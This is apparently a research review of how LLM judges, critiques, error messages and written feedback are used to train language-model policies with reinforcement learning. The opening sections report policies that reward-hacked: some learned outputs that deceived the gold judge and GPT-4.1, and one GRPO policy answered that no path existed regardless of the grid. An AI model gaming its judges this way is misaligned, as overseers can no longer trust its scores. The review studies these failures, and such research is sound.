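Before this training, a Qwen3-14B judge that did not reason had an alpha of only 0.42 with the gold judge on 738 test answers. Afterwards its alpha was 0.88, compared with 0.86 for a 4B reasoning judge and 0.89 for an 8B one. A developer looking only at these figures might have chosen the 14B judge over the 4B one, since it agreed slightly more with the gold judge and did not have to write out its reasoning.

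The researchers then used the judges to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, with GRPO on about 117,000 new requests for up to 1,200 steps. The policies eventually got close to the maximum score from nearly every judge they trained on. But when the gold judge scored their answers to 1,000 other requests, the scores of policies trained on judges that did not reason rose at first and then fell steeply. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but neither they nor a penalty for drifting too far from the original model prevented the fall.

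With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising, slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then much faster. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to write outputs that deceived the gold judge too. More than 100 answers from one of the Llama policies all used the same strategy. The gold judge's instructions already warned against answers designed to get a high score, and rewriting them to target this strategy did not help.

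The outputs also misled a judge not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared each model's answers with a baseline model's. The Llama policy trained on the 4B reasoning judge scored 89.6% on creative writing, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's much stronger o3. It scored only 39.1% on the harder technical prompts, and the other two policies scored lower on the benchmark. A developer checking with a second LLM judge would still have caught the reward hacking in policies trained on judges without reasoning, but not in this Llama policy.

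### Rubrics, longer reasoning and the gold judge's reasoning

Liu and colleagues varied the judges in several ways to find out what caused the difference. The table shows how closely each trained judge agreed with the gold judge on the fixed test, and how the gold scores of policies trained with that judge changed.

| Judge used in training | Alpha with the gold judge | Gold scores of the policies |
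|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | rose, then collapsed |
| 8B, about 40 tokens of reasoning | 0.80 | severe reward hacking |
| 8B, about 200 tokens of reasoning | 0.86 | better, but below the longest reasoning |
| 8B, about 980 tokens of reasoning | 0.89 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 0.86 | reward hacking |

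The gold judge wrote a rubric for each request. These rubrics raised the alpha of an untrained 14B judge from 0.42 to 0.61 and gave the trained one the highest agreement in the table. They did not prevent reward hacking, although case-specific rubrics have improved training in other experiments.

Longer reasoning helped, but reasoning alone was not enough. The judge in the last row was trained to reason using only rewards for accurate scores, and it never saw the gold judge's reasoning. Policies trained with this judge got high scores from it but low scores from the gold judge. The main pattern also held for an 8B judge that compared two answers instead of scoring them one at a time. With reasoning, it produced a Llama policy that scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, again by deceiving GPT-4.1. Without reasoning, it led to ordinary reward hacking.

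The fixed test probably missed these differences because its answers came from the same collection as the judges' training data. After hundreds of training steps, a policy writes answers unlike any in that collection, and a judge that is accurate on ordinary answers can still be easy to exploit on unusual ones.

Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential. That access did raise the gold scores, but this does not show that such judges are better overseers, because the gold judge both taught the smaller judges and graded the policies. A judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning probably also learns its blind spots, so an answer that deceives the imitation is likely to deceive the original. This would explain why judges that learned to reason on their own did not have the same effect. The only independent measure of quality was the researchers' own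 reading, so the experiment cannot show how much the answers really improved before the policies learned to deceive.

### Revising an answer from a critique

A score measures how well the policy did but doesn't include the reasons. If a judge gives the file-upload function 4 out of 10, the policy has to find the flaw by trial and error. It can repair the faulty line on its next attempt if a critic writes that the storage path uses a file name supplied by the user.

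*Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, includes an early test of whether writing a critique helps a model revise its answer. The model either criticized its own answer for being harmful and then rewrote it, or rewrote it without a critique. A preference model, trained to predict which answers are less harmful, then scored the revisions. Critiques improved the scores of small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones, for which the request to revise was evidently enough. The 52B model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, though its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. Anthropic kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

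Smaller models still benefit from criticizing themselves. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), adding a critique step raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 55.6% to 58.0% on MATH500, and from 0% to 6.7% (two of 30 questions) on a harder competition. But if the same model writes both the answer and the critique, the critique contains no information the model did not already have.

A critic's feedback improves a revision more when it contains information the writer lacks. *CriticGEC* (2026) tested this on Chinese grammar correction, with Qwen3 making the corrections. A critic trained for the task raised the F0.5 score, which weights precision more heavily than recall, from 19.0 to 46.4 on one test set. A Qwen3-8B critic without this training lowered performance. When the feedback only marked a correction as right or wrong, the model found slightly more errors but introduced many false corrections,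 because the feedback showed that something had to change but not what.

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) controls for the chance that a model succeeds on a second attempt by luck. It compares up to five independent attempts with up to five in a row, where the model sees feedback after each failure. On a test of reasoning in specialist domains, no model solved more than about 14% of the tasks with independent attempts, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% with feedback. Models tended to fix far more of the failed requirements when the critic had the grading rubric, so much of the benefit seems to come from telling the model what the grader requires.

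Models also differ in how well they use feedback. On HumanEval Pro, a programming benchmark, the gap between the best and worst model was 10.8 points when models made independent attempts and 51.7 points when they saw details of the tests they had failed. On an instruction-following benchmark, feedback instead narrowed the gap from 33.3 points to 6.7. Yen and colleagues found that some models resubmitted the same answer, while others fixed everything the feedback mentioned but broke requirements they had already met.

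### Training on critiques from a stronger model

Revision helps only while a critic is available. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted a policy to learn from critiques during training and then do well on its first attempt without critiques. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in two ways.

In self-distillation, the policy answers a question, reads a critique and writes a revised answer. Training then makes the policy more likely to write the revised answer when it sees only the question. The size of the change depends on how much better the revised answer scores than the average first attempt. GRPO's usual comparison, with the other revised answers, can remove the training signal. If a quarter of the first attempts are correct and all the revised answers are, each revised answer scores 0.75 above the average first attempt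 but no higher than the average revised answer.

In feedback modeling, the policy also learns to predict the critic's words from the question and its own answer. This lets it learn even when every attempt in a group fails, which leaves GRPO with no difference in scores to learn from. Such failures are common on hard questions, since a policy with a 1% chance of success per attempt fails all eight attempts 92% of the time.

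The table shows first-attempt results without feedback. The last row is an LLM judge's score out of 10.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO, scores only | Self-distillation | Feedback modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path through a grid | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 mathematics competition | 2.5% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
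| Story writing (LitBench) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The gains were large on the puzzles and small in mathematics. On the grid task, GRPO alone stopped improving because the policy learned to answer that no path existed, regardless of the grid. A critique could identify the move the policy had overlooked.

Self-distillation did much worse when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct, so the content of the critiques mattered, not just the extra attempt. But the critic, Qwen3-235B, has about 30 times as many parameters as the policy and could often work out the correct answers, which it was not shown. In one published example, its critique lists every cell on the way to the destination, which is nearly the whole solution. The experiment therefore shows that critiques can pass on a stronger model's knowledge. It does not show that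 they do this better than the stronger model's own solutions would, because it included no policy trained on such solutions. Developers of the strongest models also have no stronger critic to use.

### Training on error messages and test results

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, avoid the need for a stronger critic by using messages from the programming environment, such as a failed test or a division by zero. The policy does not write a new answer. It rereads its old one with the message in view, and the method calculates how much more or less likely each token has become:

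advantage of a token = log(probability with the feedback / probability without it).

Suppose a user wants all the numbers up to n, the policy writes a function that includes n, and the feedback is that n should be left out. If the feedback lowers the probability of the token that adds n from 60% to 10%, that token gets a value of log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8. Tokens whose probabilities the feedback doesn't change get about zero. GRPO would give every token in the failed answer the same negative value, including the correct ones.

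On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with GRPO. The method matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. Here, the environment supplied facts that were unavailable to the policy when it wrote its answer.

The method can also work without written feedback. On science questions and tool use, where the environment gave only a score, Hübotter and colleagues gave the policy one of its successful answers when it reread a failed one. Average accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. The method beat GRPO in seven of ten combinations of model and task, but most of the average lead came from Olmo3-7B on chemistry, which scored 80.0%, compared with 56.7% under GRPO. Some of the benefit on programming may likewise come from assigning credit to individual tokens rather than from the error messages.

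*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) tested the same kind of self-distillation with and without the results of running the code, on a different programming task, writing fast code for graphics processors. Success averaged 26.3% with these results and 30.4% without them. Three training runs are too few to prove that the results did harm, but each run was worse with them. The scores on this task already reflected how fast the code ran, so the written results may have added little. The policy also received error messages without its failed code beside them, which would make the messages harder to use.

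### Rewriting a prompt from feedback

Developers can also change the policy's instructions instead of its weights. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this in a loop.

1. It runs an AI system on a few tasks and collects the outputs, the scores and any written feedback.
2. An LLM reads these and rewrites one of the system's prompts.
3. If the new prompt scores better on the same tasks, GEPA keeps it and tests it on a larger set.
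4. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise at random from those that do best on at least one task, with more weight on prompts that lead on many.

The table compares GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B. GRPO made 24,000 attempts in each row.

| Task | Starting score | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts allowed for GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
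| HoVer (finding evidence for a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (answering without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 mathematics competition | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA's average score was about six points higher than GRPO's, and it took far fewer attempts. It used most of those attempts to test candidate prompts, and needed only 79 to 737 training attempts to reach its best results. But GRPO barely improved on the starting score for HotpotQA and fell below it on IFBench, so it may have been a weak baseline on those tasks.

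The feedback also contained facts that the scores left out. On HotpotQA and HoVer, where GEPA had its largest leads, the feedback named the relevant documents that the system had not yet found. On IFBench it listed the instructions that the answer had broken, and on PUPA it gave separate scores for quality and privacy. GRPO received only a total score. These results support giving a model more detailed information about its failures, but they do not show that an LLM's opinion of an answer is more useful than a score.

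GEPA's success also came partly from scores. On four of the tasks, it raised the overall result by 12.4 points with its usual way of choosing which prompt to revise, but by only 6.1 points with the same kind of written feedback when it always revised the prompt with the best average score. With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA gained 12.2 points over all six tasks, while two other text-based methods, TextGrad and Trace, gained only 6.1 and 3.3 using the same scores and nearly the same feedback. GEPA drew its changes from the text and used the scores to select which ones to keep, so a bad suggestion usually wasted a few attempts but did no lasting damage.

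### Text and scores from the same judge

Testing whether text itself is more useful than a number requires both from the same judge. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came close to this. GPT-5-nano commented on and scored each answer. GRPO used the scores, while the paper's own method used the comments.

Their method puts the comment before the question and trains the policy to reproduce the answer that received it. The policy thereby learns what kind of answer goes with "correct and clear" and what kind goes with "incoherent". When somebody later uses the model, a positive comment in front of the question makes it more likely to write a good answer. In symbols,

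p(answer | question, comment) ∝ p(answer | question) × p(comment | question, answer).

The policy learned this connection well. After the first stage of training, its accuracy on MATH500 was 68.5% with a positive comment in front of the question and 17.1% with a negative one, compared with 63.8% before training. In the second stage, the policy writes new answers after positive comments and learns from GPT-5-nano's comments on those answers.

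Training on written comments and training on scores led to nearly the same final accuracy. On five mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 38.7% with comments and 38.4% with GRPO, up from 27.0%. On three tests of general reasoning, it averaged 47.8% with comments and 47.5% with the best method that used scores. Luo and colleagues also tried comments in the style of an ordinary user, which are vaguer than a reviewer's. In a smaller version of the experiment, the model scored 32.8% in mathematics with these comments and 35.3% with reviewer-style comments.

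The method still relies partly on scores. For the first stage, the researchers chose one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, so they needed to know which answers were correct. They also used GPT-5-nano's scores to pick the positive comments. They argue that comments avoid reward hacking, because GPT-5-nano gave their policy lower scores than the GRPO policy although both were about equally accurate. But since the GRPO policy was no less accurate, the experiment is weak evidence that comments protect against harmful reward hacking.

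Written feedback can also keep pushing a policy in the same wrong direction. Some of the positive comments in the experiment praised short answers. The policy then wrote shorter answers, GPT-5-nano praised those for being short, and each round of training shortened them further until training became unstable. When the researchers removed comments about length, the answers grew steadily longer and training was more stable.

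A policy can also learn to follow critiques that are wrong. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of these methods, warns that training on complete critiques preserves the most information but may teach a model to follow them indiscriminately. A wrong score shifts the policy slightly toward or away from an answer it has already written, and later scores can cancel the effect. A wrong critique can make the policy change a correct line of code, and if training rewards the policy for following the critique, it will learn to do the same next time. Testing the revised code before training on it would catch many of these mistakes, but stories and advice can't be tested this way.
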